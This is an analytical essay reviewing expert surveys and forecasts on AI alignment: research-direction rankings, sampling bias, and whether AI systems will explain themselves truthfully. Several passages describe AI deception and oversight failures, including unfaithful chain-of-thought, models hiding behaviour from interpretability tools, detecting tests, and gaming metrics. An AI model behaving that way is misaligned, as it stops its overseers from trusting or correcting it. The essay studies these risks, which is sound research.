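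Two neighbouring areas ranked even lower. Research on causal incentives, which tries to describe mathematically what an AI system has reason to influence, came 71st, and applications of control theory came 72nd. Verifiable architectures came 45th, and experts disagreed about them more than about any other area that O'Brien and colleagues identify as contentious. Experts are therefore as divided on theory as on interpretability, which AE Studio's survey could not show because it used a single category.

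### Is a low rating of agent foundations a forecast of failure?

There is a reasonable case that theory is less promising than other directions. AE Studio's respondents and both MATS groups put it last, and O'Brien's experts put the areas nearest to agent foundations in the lower half. The O'Brien result is particularly hard to dismiss as outsiders' prejudice, because O'Brien's team invited people who were first authors on important publications in each area, and respondents then chose categories that matched their expertise. Many of those who rated embedded agency probably knew the subject well, and some may have worked on it. Such people would, if anything, be likely to rate it too generously, yet their average rating was close to neutral.

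The history of the field offers some support too. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to the 2023 catalogue, includes a "graveyard" of ideas that seem to be dead. One is logical inductors, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and among the best-known results of agent foundations. A researcher who had seen such results fail to produce usable alignment methods would have good reason to doubt the next ones.

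But the graveyard does not reliably predict which directions will fail. It also includes debate, listed there as renamed, but researchers have since gone back to working on it under its old name. Arb Research's 2025 catalogue lists several new papers on debate, including a sketch of how a developer might use it to argue that a system is safe.

The wording of the O'Brien survey also makes it doubtful that a low importance rating is a forecast of failure. Respondents rate importance on the assumption that researchers have resolved the area's core challenges and that people are using the solutions. A respondent who is certain that research on embedded agency will never make progress could therefore still rate it 5 for importance. A low rating means that success would do little to prevent severe harm. Preventing many of the harms that meet the threshold of 100 deaths, such as a model helping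 terrorists, does not require a theory of agency.

Tractability is closer to a forecast, but only of what an extra $10 million would achieve in two years. Most foundational work would rate poorly by that standard. Suppose a theorist expects a 30% chance of a decisive result after 15 years and nothing measurable in the first five. She should disagree with the tractability statement, even though she thinks a 30% chance is excellent for such a hard problem. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage this kind of research. If AGI arrives within five years, however, her theory will be too late, so a low tractability rating would then amount to a forecast of failure.

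AE Studio's ranking has a different weakness. Every respondent could rate all four categories, so the larger directions had more insiders rating them. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents work on evaluations or interpretability and ten on theory, and that everyone gives their own direction 5 and every other direction 3. Evaluations and interpretability will average 4.2 and theory 3.2, although nobody has evidence that either is better. Arb Research's staffing estimates suggest that the real difference in size is also large.

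The two surveys have nearly opposite faults. AE Studio's survey may have favored directions with many researchers, because every respondent rated every direction. In O'Brien's, most people rated what they knew, so loyalty to their own subjects should have raised scores fairly evenly across the list. Evaluations scored very well in both surveys, so their popularity is unlikely to come only from the number of people working on them. Theory ranked in the lower half of both, but much less clearly in O'Brien's, where specialists gave the ratings.

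Researchers may also favour work whose progress they can see. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are a "local optimum", better than similar approaches but possibly worse than a very different one that would show less progress at first. A researcher who moves from interpretability to a new theory gives up publications and colleagues for several years before finding out whether the theory is any good. If most researchers avoid such a move, the neglected direction will have fewer results to show and will look even less promising in the next survey.

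This argument serves AE Studio's interests and doesn't show that a better direction exists, but AE Studio's warning about its own result is sound. Berg and colleagues do not think the ranking is a reason for everyone to abandon theory for mechanistic interpretability, and they say many respondents made similar points in their comments. The ranking records what one group of researchers thought of directions already listed in Arb Research's catalogue. Arb Research admits that the catalogue mostly covers work on problems clear enough to write a paper about, so an early-stage agenda may not have been listed for respondents to rate.

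"Theory" also includes subjects with quite different prospects. Kidd counted cooperative AI as theory, though he noted that some of it is empirical. In the O'Brien survey, every area in the closely related category of interactions among multiple AI systems ranked in the top 30. Some of the work that AE Studio's respondents ranked last may therefore have had good prospects all along, or have gained them within a year as companies began to deploy more AI agents.

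### Promising directions in a field that may fail

O'Brien and colleagues found that 52 of their 53 respondents agreed that at least one area was both important and tractable, which they describe as broad optimism. This standard is easy to meet. If a respondent rated ten areas and had an independent 40% chance of judging each one both important and tractable, the chance of approving at least one would be more than 99%. Respondents also chose to rate areas they knew, and many had already judged those areas worth years of work.

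A research direction's promise depends on how much difference additional work would make, whereas whether the field is on track depends on whether all the work together will be enough. Suppose a researcher gives alignment a 10% chance of success before AGI and thinks that $10 million for evaluations would raise it to 12%. If she knows of no better use for the money, she would rate evaluations very highly on both of O'Brien's questions, while still expecting an 88% chance of failure even with the money.

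The chance of overall success depends on how many directions have to succeed, as well as on how promising each one is. Suppose evaluations, interpretability and scalable oversight each have a 60% chance of working, independently of one another. If a developer needs all three, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. It rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 94%, if any one of them is enough. Two researchers who gave every direction the same rating could therefore still disagree this much about the field. Neither AE Studio nor O'Brien and colleagues asked how many directions would have to succeed.

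Of the 15 areas that experts rated highest, O'Brien and colleagues classify nine as evaluation, detection or monitoring of harms, rather than theory or solutions aimed at root causes. Researchers could succeed in most of these 15 areas, know in detail how dangerous their models were, and still have no method for aligning them.

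## Forecasts about interpretability and oversight

Only a few survey questions are about whether a method will work. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers whether AI systems would be able to explain their own choices in 2028 and 2043. In 2026 CaML asked whether deceptive systems would be able to hide from interpretability tools. None of these questions mentions debate or weak-to-strong supervision, so they relate only indirectly to scalable oversight.

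### True reasons in 2028

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice. They counted a reason as true only if the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way people can understand, even if the decision itself is wrong. They asked because a system whose reasoning nobody can follow might treat people unjustly or, at worst, secretly pursue harm. The question was new that year and received 912 answers. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers tested the new questions in interviews with computer science graduate students and others.

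| Answer | Probability range | Share of respondents | Midpoint | Share × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 26% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% | 25% | 8.75% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |

The last column adds up to about 36%, which is a rough average of the respondents' probabilities. Using midpoints is a guess about where in each range people's real estimates lay. If everyone's estimate had been at the bottom of its range, the average would be about 25%, and if everyone's had been at the top, about 47%. So on any assumption the average is below an even chance. (AI Impacts prints 5% instead of 26% for "very unlikely" on its results page. This must be a misprint, since the shares would then add up to only 80%.)

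The 36% is not the share of systems that will explain themselves truthfully, or how often any one system will do so. Respondents also disagreed widely about how likely the outcome was, with about a quarter almost ruling it out and a fifth thinking it likely or very likely.

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman a loan and cites her low income as the reason. By the survey's standard, this is the true reason only if her income, and not, say, her postcode, led to the refusal. The explanation could be false because the system lacks accurate information about its own workings, or because its training rewarded reasons that sound acceptable. The decision might also depend on thousands of small influences that no short explanation could capture.

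A researcher at a leading AI company described an extreme case of this in an interview for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A system might do things that humans could not understand even with its best explanation, just as a ten-year-old could not follow an explanation of how today's language models work. Even if the system were perfectly honest, the answer to the ESPAI question would still be no.

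The definition also makes the question an imperfect forecast of interpretability research. If the bank's engineers had a tool that revealed the postcode's influence, interpretability would have succeeded, but the AI itself would still have given a false explanation. Two respondents who expected the same progress in research could therefore give different answers. One who followed the definition closely would answer no, while another might think that the bank could pass on what the tool had found, and answer yes.

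A different ESPAI question set a much lower standard. One of the 39 tasks was to explain a machine's moves in any computer game it plays well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman", and such an explanation can still be false. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave this task at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, by 2033. "Feasible" meant only that one of the best-resourced companies could build such a system in less than a year if it chose to.

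### Trustworthy explanations in 2043

Respondents estimated how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was an "even chance" (40–60%) that at least some could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait.

The answer for 2043 is more optimistic than the median answer for 2028, which was "unlikely". Respondents may expect fifteen more years of research to bring progress, and it could well do so, but the 2043 question also set an easier condition by asking about "at least some" systems instead of "typical" ones. If only one of twenty leading systems explained its actions reliably in 2043, the answer would be yes, even if typical systems had not improved. The survey therefore cannot separate expected progress from the effect of the easier condition.

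An even chance is rather gloomy for such an easy condition, since it leaves about the same chance that no leading system in 2043 could be trusted to explain itself. The same survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Multiplying the two probabilities would be a mistake, because the forecasts come from different sets of respondents and nobody asked how the events are related. But together they leave a substantial possibility that machines will be close to outperforming people at every task while none gives a trustworthy account of what it is doing.

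Other traits on the list affect how hard such systems would be to supervise. Grace and colleagues found that 82.3% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69.1% thought it likely or very likely that some would frequently surprise people. Supervisors can test only for behaviour they have thought of. For example, a delivery system might improve its figures by marking parcels as delivered before they leave the warehouse, and a supervisor who checked only delivery times would think it was working well. But unexpected methods can also be valuable, such as a new proof of a theorem, so the 82.3% figure does not mean that respondents expected oversight to fail.

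The phrase "at least some" better suits another trait on the list, taking actions to attain power, because a single system that seized power could do enormous damage even if all the others behaved well. A single truthful system does little for people who use other systems, so the phrase makes the question about explanations less informative about safety.

### Tests of models' own explanations

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that precedes the answer, and users often take it as a record of how the model decided. In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether that record is accurate in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions and included hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the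 chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

Those models are now old, and the hints were so easy to use that a model could follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything down. When a problem is so hard that a model can solve it only by writing out the steps, the chain of thought may be much more revealing, because the model uses those steps to reach its answer. Explanations may still be useful, but the experiment shows that users cannot assume they are accurate.

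False explanations do not require dishonesty either. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human text and learned a different way to add during training.

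As in the example of the bank's engineers, but on a small scale, an interpretability method found the true reason where the model's own account was wrong. The same researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Explaining a two-digit sum is also much simpler than explaining why a system refused a loan.

OpenAI also reported a setback in September 2026. Its GPT-6 Astra model showed reduced chain-of-thought monitorability, which is the degree to which a supervisor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. The company researcher who described the ten-year-old also named a more drastic milestone, when models stop using a chain of thought and no readable reasoning remains. Reduced monitorability is less severe, but it removes some of the evidence supervisors now rely on. With about two years left, the 61%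 who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" for 2028 look more likely than not to be right.

### Can deceptive systems hide from interpretability tools?

In its second round of polls, CaML asked for opinions on the statement that deceptive AIs "will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". As examples, it said that a model could encode a behaviour in several pathways, so that disabling one would leave the others working, or move the behaviour into a form that the tools do not capture.

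On the EA Forum, 84% of voters agreed, the second-strongest result of the round. CaML's 14 panellists were divided, with a reported average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. If positions on the scale are read as probabilities, the average panellist gave the statement about a 54% chance. With so few panellists and so wide a spread, a slightly different panel could easily have leaned the other way.

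The forum and the panel may be closer than they appear, because the forum's 84% is a share of voters and the panel's +0.4 is an average. If 84 of 100 voters agreed at +1 and the other 16 disagreed at −3, the average would be +0.36, close to the panel's. CaML's write-up gives no forum average for this statement, so the size of the gap is unclear. CaML also added clarifications to the polls after hearing from the panel, so the two groups may have read slightly different statements.

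One panellist thought deceptive AIs would evade the tools only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the systems much influence over training, for example by letting them train their successors. With reasonable precautions, the panellist did not expect the problem to be adversarially difficult. Another said it would "depend a lot on specifics", and a third expected an arms race between hiding and detection.

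A developer might apply training pressure by penalising a model whenever a tool detects signs of deception. The model might become honest, but it might also learn to deceive in ways the tool misses, and the training would reward both outcomes equally. A cautious developer would therefore use the tool only to check the finished model. If this panellist is right, the success of interpretability depends partly on whether companies have the discipline to do that, which a forecast based only on the quality of the tools would not account for.

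In the predicted arms race, neither side would win permanently, so whether the tools work would depend on the date and on which models researchers were examining. A developer could not treat a clean result from last year's tool as evidence about this year's model.

CaML also polled people on the forecast that benchmarks, mainly those for safety and alignment, will become useless because models can tell when someone is testing them. "Useless" meant that nobody should still treat the results as evidence of how models behave outside tests. CaML does not discuss the result in its write-up, but the poll can still be viewed on the EA Forum. If this forecast and the one about interpretability both came true, supervisors could not rely on either a model's behaviour in tests or an inspection of its internal workings.

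### Forecasts that bear on automated alignment research

Several of the 39 tasks in ESPAI resemble alignment research, much of which consists of machine-learning experiments, though no question mentions automating alignment research itself. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that by 2028 an AI could download and fine-tune an open-source language model without help. They expected AI to take longer to complete whole projects. The combined forecast reached 50% after 12 years (2035) for replicating a published machine-learning study, and after 19 years (2042) for carrying out a new study from a one-sentence description and writing it up well enough for a leading conference.

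If the company leaders who expect full automation of AI research and development by 2035 or earlier are right, ESPAI's forecast of 2042 was much too late. Alignment researchers might then get the extra labour sooner, but the more powerful systems would also arrive sooner.

A conference paper is also a weak test of whether an AI can help with alignment. Reviewers judge whether a study is interesting and competent, but they do not normally ask whether its author deliberately left out a result. That omission would matter if the author were an AI system reporting on whether systems like itself are safe. None of the ESPAI tasks would settle the dispute at the 2026 summit over whether automated researchers would help safety more than capabilities.

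### When events will settle the forecasts

| Forecast | Respondents' answer | Date | Main obstacle to scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AIs can hide from interpretability tools | 84% of forum voters agreed; panel averaged +0.4 | Mid-2028 | Successful hiding may go unnoticed |
| Users can know typical systems' true reasons | Average of about 36% | 2028 | Checking an explanation requires knowledge of the internal process |
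| An AI can explain game moves to a layman | At least 50% by then | 2033 | Companies may never try to build it |
| An AI can carry out and write up a machine-learning study | 50% by then | 2042 | A conference could test this fairly easily |
| Some systems can be trusted to explain their actions | "Even chance" | 2043 | The question does not specify whose trust counts |

The forecast about true reasons in 2028 would be easier to refute than to confirm. Researchers can show that models are unreliable in this respect by planting a hint and finding that they regularly leave it out of their explanations. To show that an explanation is correct, researchers have to compare it with what happened inside the network, which requires interpretability methods that work. If the methods are still poor in 2028, a few systems might be giving true explanations that no one can verify. Users would then arguably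 not "know" the reasons, since they would have no good grounds for believing them.

CaML told voters to read its forward-looking statements as covering roughly the next two years, so the item on interpretability tools runs to mid-2028. Researchers could test it with a model organism. One team would train a model to misbehave and hide it, and another would search for the misbehaviour with the best tools available. A single model that escaped detection would make the statement true as worded, because the wording is only that deceptive AIs "will be able to" hide. CaML's summary of the result omits "able to" and describes deceptive AIs as evading the tools. That stronger claim is much harder to check, because researchers could not count the systems that hid successfully outside the laboratory.

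Demonstrations are more useful for forecasts about capabilities than for forecasts about oversight. In another interview for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, an AI researcher at a non-profit argued that an AI that trained a small language model on its own would be a meaningful sign, even if it could not do so very reliably. An oversight method has to meet a stricter standard, because a method that catches a deceptive model once and misses the next nine has failed, even if the one success was real.

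Even a clear result in 2028 would be weak evidence of how well the respondents forecast, because it would be a single event. A common measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. If the answer is no, a respondent who gave 5% scores 0.0025, one who gave 36% scores about 0.13, and one who gave 75% scores about 0.56. If it is yes, the respondent who gave 5% does worst. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone will be able to calculate these scores and see how the more accurate respondents answered the survey's other questions.

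## Who answered, and how far the samples support the conclusions

Some survey teams wrote to named people and counted the replies, while others posted a link and waited for volunteers. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Survey | Date | Sampling frame | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 2016 | Authors at two AI conferences | About 1,650 | 352 | 21% |
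| ESPAI | 2022 | Random half of the authors at the same two conferences | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI | 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |
| Field | Published 2025 | Mostly authors at one AI conference | 1,090 | About 110 | 10% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 2024–25 | Authors of important publications in each area | 515 | 53 | 10% |
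| Bensinger | May 2021 | Researchers at or near six organisations | About 117 | 44 | 38% |
| DeepMind alignment team | 2022 | Members of the team | – | 8 | – |
| Conjecture | April 2023 | Its own staff | – | 23 | – |
| McLean | 2023–24 | Experts chosen for interviews | – | 17 | – |
| AE Studio | Early 2024 | Readers of forum posts | Unknown | About 125 | None |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | People at one event | – | 59 | – |
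| CaML, panel | 2026 | Researchers it approached | – | 14 | – |
| CaML, open polls | Summer 2026 | Readers of the EA Forum and related sites | Unknown | 1,444 votes on 15 statements | None |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the 2016 count of respondents, and the numbers invited in 2016 and 2022 are calculated from the response rates. ESPAI has the clearest sampling frame, but its response rate has fallen in every round.

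### Chance error

A random sample seldom matches its population exactly. Suppose 10% of AE Studio's 125 respondents agreed that alignment research was on track, about the most that its later phrase "fewer than one in ten" allows. The standard error, which measures how much such a percentage varies between random samples, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 125), or about 2.7 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. A more exact calculation gives about 6% to 17%, which extends further above 10% than below it because samples vary more when the true share is 17% than when it is 6%.

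The calculation assumes that every alignment researcher was equally likely to end up in the sample. When respondents select themselves, it measures only the smallest part of the error, and recruiting more volunteers in the same way doesn't reduce the rest. For example, the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a question adapted from ESPAI, about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range before the event, compared with 5% among ESPAI's respondents. An audience ten times as large would probably still have had a median near 50%. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, though, because the organisers also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of letting people give any number, and asked more than two years after ESPAI.

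### Non-response

Everyone in a sampling frame either responds or does not, so the true figure is a weighted average of the two groups. It follows that

bias = share who did not respond × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure).

In the 2023 ESPAI, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, but 85% of those invited did not respond. If only 50% of the non-respondents wanted this, the true figure would be 53%, and the survey's figure would be 17 percentage points too high (0.85 × 20). If 60% had responded, the same 20-point gap between respondents and non-respondents would have caused a bias of only 8 points.

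When a survey has a mailing list, its organisers always know the first factor but can only estimate the second. Neither is known for AE Studio's survey.

### Worst cases and the size of the field

A reader asked AE Studio how many alignment researchers there were and what share the survey had reached. An estimate of the field's size at least makes it possible to work out how wrong the result could be.

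Suppose the 125 respondents came from a field of 500, and 10% of the respondents agreed that research was on track. The 375 people who did not respond make up 75% of the field, so the share of the whole field that agrees could be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of them agree, to 77.5%, if all of them do. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about the people who did not respond.

With the older estimate of 300 alignment researchers, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 63%. Arb Research's 2025 catalogue implies a much larger field. It gives figures of over 500 people in iterative alignment, at least 100 in reverse-engineering networks and over 100 in tests of capabilities, which add up to at least 700 if nobody appears in more than one group. The range would be about 2% to 84% in a field of 700, and about 1% to 89% in a field of 1,000.

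These larger figures do not exactly match the population surveyed in 2024. Some people in Arb Research's total joined the field after early 2024 and could not have answered. Others adjust the behaviour of commercial models, and AE Studio might not have considered them alignment researchers. But anyone who cites the survey as evidence of what the field thinks now is also making a claim about the newcomers, so the wider ranges apply.

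The 2023 ESPAI had over twenty times as many respondents but isn't much better by this standard. Its response rate was 15%, and 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 10.5% to 95.5%. The width of that range depends only on the response rate, so the larger sample doesn't narrow it. Nobody believes the extreme values, and the disputes over these surveys are about how much the people who didn't respond are likely to differ from those who did.

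### Were AE Studio's respondents too junior?

One critic of AE Studio's sample had started the survey but abandoned it, having expected something short and found a long form with compulsory questions that didn't seem interesting. The critic also thought that AE Studio, as a little-known, for-profit newcomer to the field, would put off many researchers or make them less candid. The critic therefore expected the respondents to be people who valued their time less and who tended to be junior and less involved, often without a full-time job in alignment. Even those who said they led organisations might, the critic thought, be running small, informal groups.

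AE Studio replied that a guess about who would respond is weak evidence of who actually did. It said that most of the sample had funding and more than a year's experience, and it listed the employers respondents had named, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. It also pointed out that a $40 donation for 15 minutes amounts to $160 an hour, roughly the rate of someone who earns $330,000 a year.

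The last point is fair, but the figures support both sides. About 75% of respondents had more than a year's experience but only about 40% had two years or more, so roughly a third were in their second year. Most respondents were neither complete beginners nor established researchers. The list of 24 organisations shows that respondents came from a wide range of places, but not how many came from each. One respondent was enough to put OpenAI on the list, which includes training programmes as well as employers. Google DeepMind is not on it, but respondents could decline to name their organisation. The donation went to a charity, not to the respondent, and came to $80 an hour for the person who took 30 minutes.

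A junior sample distorts the results only if junior and senior researchers answer differently. AE Studio's main results did not change under stricter inclusion criteria, though respondents who had published were less keen on a pause. But filtering compares only the senior and junior people who volunteered, so it cannot show whether the senior researchers who ignored the post would have agreed with those who answered it.

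### Did the summit's attendees come from one cluster?

A critic of the February 2026 poll of safety leaders wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the outlook of one cluster in effective altruism. The critic estimated that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Attendees had then received memos by prominent members of the cluster urging more attention to the danger of people using AI to seize power. The poll found that attendees wanted more resources for that danger, and the critic saw this as an echo chamber amplifying existing voices.

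The organiser accepted that the attendees were a selected group, as expected at an event about existential risk, and that some had read the memos before answering. However, the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about this danger received many votes, while some of those highlighted at first received fewer. The organiser did not have complete data but thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

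The votes do not show whether the memos caused the interest in the subject, because attendees might have voted for a memo that had just persuaded them. Comparing early and late answers would be better evidence. If people who answered before the memos appeared were just as keen on the subject as those who answered later, the memos could not have been the cause.

Another commenter thought the organiser had missed the main point, that several other clusters also care about existential risk. These include MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems, and Anthropic. This commenter also objected to the word "leaders", since any gathering of that size includes people with very different amounts of influence. A third commenter noted that people who expect AGI to be far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders, so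 the poll's dates would tend to be early.

Attendees leaned slightly towards fewer resources for misaligned AI takeover, with a mean of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. The critic's figure of 30% is a guess, but if it is right and the other 70% of the field averaged +0.5, the overall mean would be about +0.31, reversing the result. The mean of +0.78 for takeover by people is more secure, because the rest of the field would have to average below −0.33 to reverse it. The poll is decent evidence of what these attendees thought, but weak evidence that the whole field wants fewer resources for the danger that alignment research addresses.

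### CaML's panel and open polls

Howie Lempel, commenting on CaML's results, counted about five animal-welfare or digital-sentience researchers among the 14 panellists, one who focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more whose work was unusually concerned with suffering. Together they made up half the panel, but he wrote that nobody would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on such subjects. He thought the caveat about this should not have come at the end. CaML agreed and offered to make this clear near the top, but added that it helped to have panellists who had thought deeply about these issues.

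The panel's interests matter more for some statements than for others. An animal-welfare researcher will probably differ from other alignment researchers on whether the field neglects animals. There is less reason to expect the same person to have an unusual opinion of interpretability tools, though knowing less about them might lead to one. On technical questions, the panel's small size is a bigger problem than its members' interests.

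The open polls had more voters but even less control over who they were. CaML advertised them on LessWrong and to readers of Scott Alexander's blog, so the voters included people who were not regular users of the EA Forum. A keen reader's vote counted as much as a full-time researcher's. Voters could also choose which statements to answer, and some evidently skipped statements, since the average one received about 96 votes and the one on progress in s-risk research received 73.

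### The argument over ESPAI's response rate

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) had a 15% response rate, which a commenter writing as lilly criticised in January 2024 in a discussion of the results Grace had posted. Lilly argued that many AI researchers are not worried about risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Leading medical journals generally want response rates above 60%. The organisers had spent about $138,000 on payments to respondents, and lilly suggested instead offering $100 each to 4,000 people chosen at random. Grace replied that the invitation had not been that specific about the topic, and that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

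AI Impacts later defended the 15% response rate as normal. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but larger mailing lists usually had lower rates, and for more than 20,000 invitations the expected rate was about 10%. This shows that the organisers did a competent job, but the results could still be biased, because respondents can differ greatly from everyone else even when the response rate is typical.

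Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimated how much uneven response rates could have skewed the results. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano thought such a large difference was implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest differences in response rates between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. A difference of that size would put the true share at around 30% if worried researchers were more likely to respond, or 50% if they were less likely.

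Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. Most of the traits they compared had no significant association with opinions about high-level machine intelligence, but people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected it about 11 years earlier than others. Researchers in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, so full participation might have made the forecast earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)*, the paper on the first round, had also reported a demographic comparison and ruled out large bias from the traits it measured. Neither comparison can detect bias from opinions that are unrelated to such traits.

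Another check was limited to respondents who had hardly thought about the issue. The median chance they gave of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. AI Impacts reasonably concludes that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the 5%. But while this check excludes people who may have taken the survey out of concern, it can't account for those who skipped it out of scorn.

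Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who read the survey questions and declined to take part because many seemed to him to assume an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She expected that people with less email or a strong wish to be heard would be more likely to respond, which would make the sample more junior. She also criticised the organisers for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

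Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering any questions. If all 492 left for Dietterich's reason and none wanted more priority for safety research, the share who did would fall from 70% to about 59%, still a majority. People who recognised the survey and never opened it are harder to account for. In 2024 the organisers gave non-respondents a link to explain their reasons, but only 12 people used it. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

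*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a separate team, describes a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at ICML and NeurIPS, the two conferences that ESPAI covered in 2016 and 2022. The response rate was 20%, and the median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%, against 5% in ESPAI. The relative difference is considerable, but the typical researcher in both surveys thought such outcomes were unlikely, though possible.

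Lilly's suggestion of higher payments is still a good way to measure bias. The organisers could offer a random group enough money to raise its response rate to, say, 40%. If this group gave much the same answers as the other respondents, the researchers who answered only for the extra money would presumably have similar opinions to those who would have answered without it. AI Impacts lists this as something it could still do.

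### Staff at the leading AI companies

Grace and colleagues found that the share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. This alone probably has little effect on the results. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, about 18% of respondents would have, compared with about 28% of everyone invited. If industry staff and academics differed by 20 points on a question, the error would be about 2 points.

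However, "industry" includes many companies that are not trying to build AGI, and the comparison does not separate out the few that are. Staff at those few are probably even scarcer in ESPAI, because its mailing list comes from academic venues and the leading companies release much of their safety research on their own websites or not at all.

The absence of company staff could matter more in surveys of alignment researchers, since Arb Research's estimates suggest that a large part of the field works at big companies. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of the field but only 20% of respondents work at these companies, and that 30% of company researchers think the field is on track, compared with 5% of everyone else. The survey would find 10% agreement, while the true figure would be 22.5%. People who improve alignment methods step by step for a living presumably don't think the approach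 is useless, so a survey could plausibly understate agreement in this way, though company researchers could also be more pessimistic than their colleagues elsewhere.

### Who becomes an alignment researcher

Even a perfect sample would contain only people who chose to work on alignment, and that choice depends partly on how hard they think the problem is. People who expect it to be easy have little reason to spend a career on it and may leave, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso did, while those who think it hopeless may never join or may leave to campaign for a pause.

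Suppose 1,000 researchers consider working on alignment, of whom 300 think the problem is easy, 400 think it is hard but possible, and 300 think it is hopeless. If 5% of the first group, 30% of the second and 10% of the third join the field, it will have 15, 120 and 30 members from the three groups. In a survey of all 165, twice as many people will call the problem hopeless as easy, although the two opinions were equally common among those who considered joining. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the third joined instead, twice as many would call it easy as hopeless.

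Nobody knows the real rates, so the direction of this bias is unclear. A poll of the 165 would still correctly report what alignment researchers think, but it would mislead a reader who took their average as the view of everyone competent to judge.

Surveys of AI researchers in general have a similar problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential. These people might expect powerful systems early, which would leave less time for alignment research, or they might expect that enough effort will solve every technical problem, including alignment.

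### Which conclusions survive

Christiano's method can also be used in reverse to work out how strong a selection effect would have to be to overturn a result. If 60% of respondents agree with a statement and 40% do not, then for a population of any size to be evenly divided, people who agree must have been 1.5 times (60/40) as likely to respond as people who do not.

| Conclusion | Share of respondents | Selection effect needed to reduce it to half |
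|---|---|---|
| Most alignment researchers did not agree that research was on track, 2024 | About 90% | 9-fold |
| Most AI researchers want more priority for safety research, 2024 | 72% | 2.6-fold |
| Most alignment researchers supported a pause or dramatic slowdown, 2024 | Just over 60% | About 1.5-fold |
| Most AI researchers consider Russell's problem at least very important, 2023 | 54% | 1.2-fold |

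The on-track result is by far the most robust, if AE Studio's figure of under 10% is correct. For half of all alignment researchers to have thought the field was on track, those who doubted it would have to have been about nine times as likely to fill in the form. That is hard to believe, since much of the form was about their personalities. A threefold difference is easier to imagine, and it would raise the true share who agreed from 10% to 25%. So it is reasonable to say that most alignment researchers in early 2024 did not think the field was on track, but not that fewer than one in ten thought it was.

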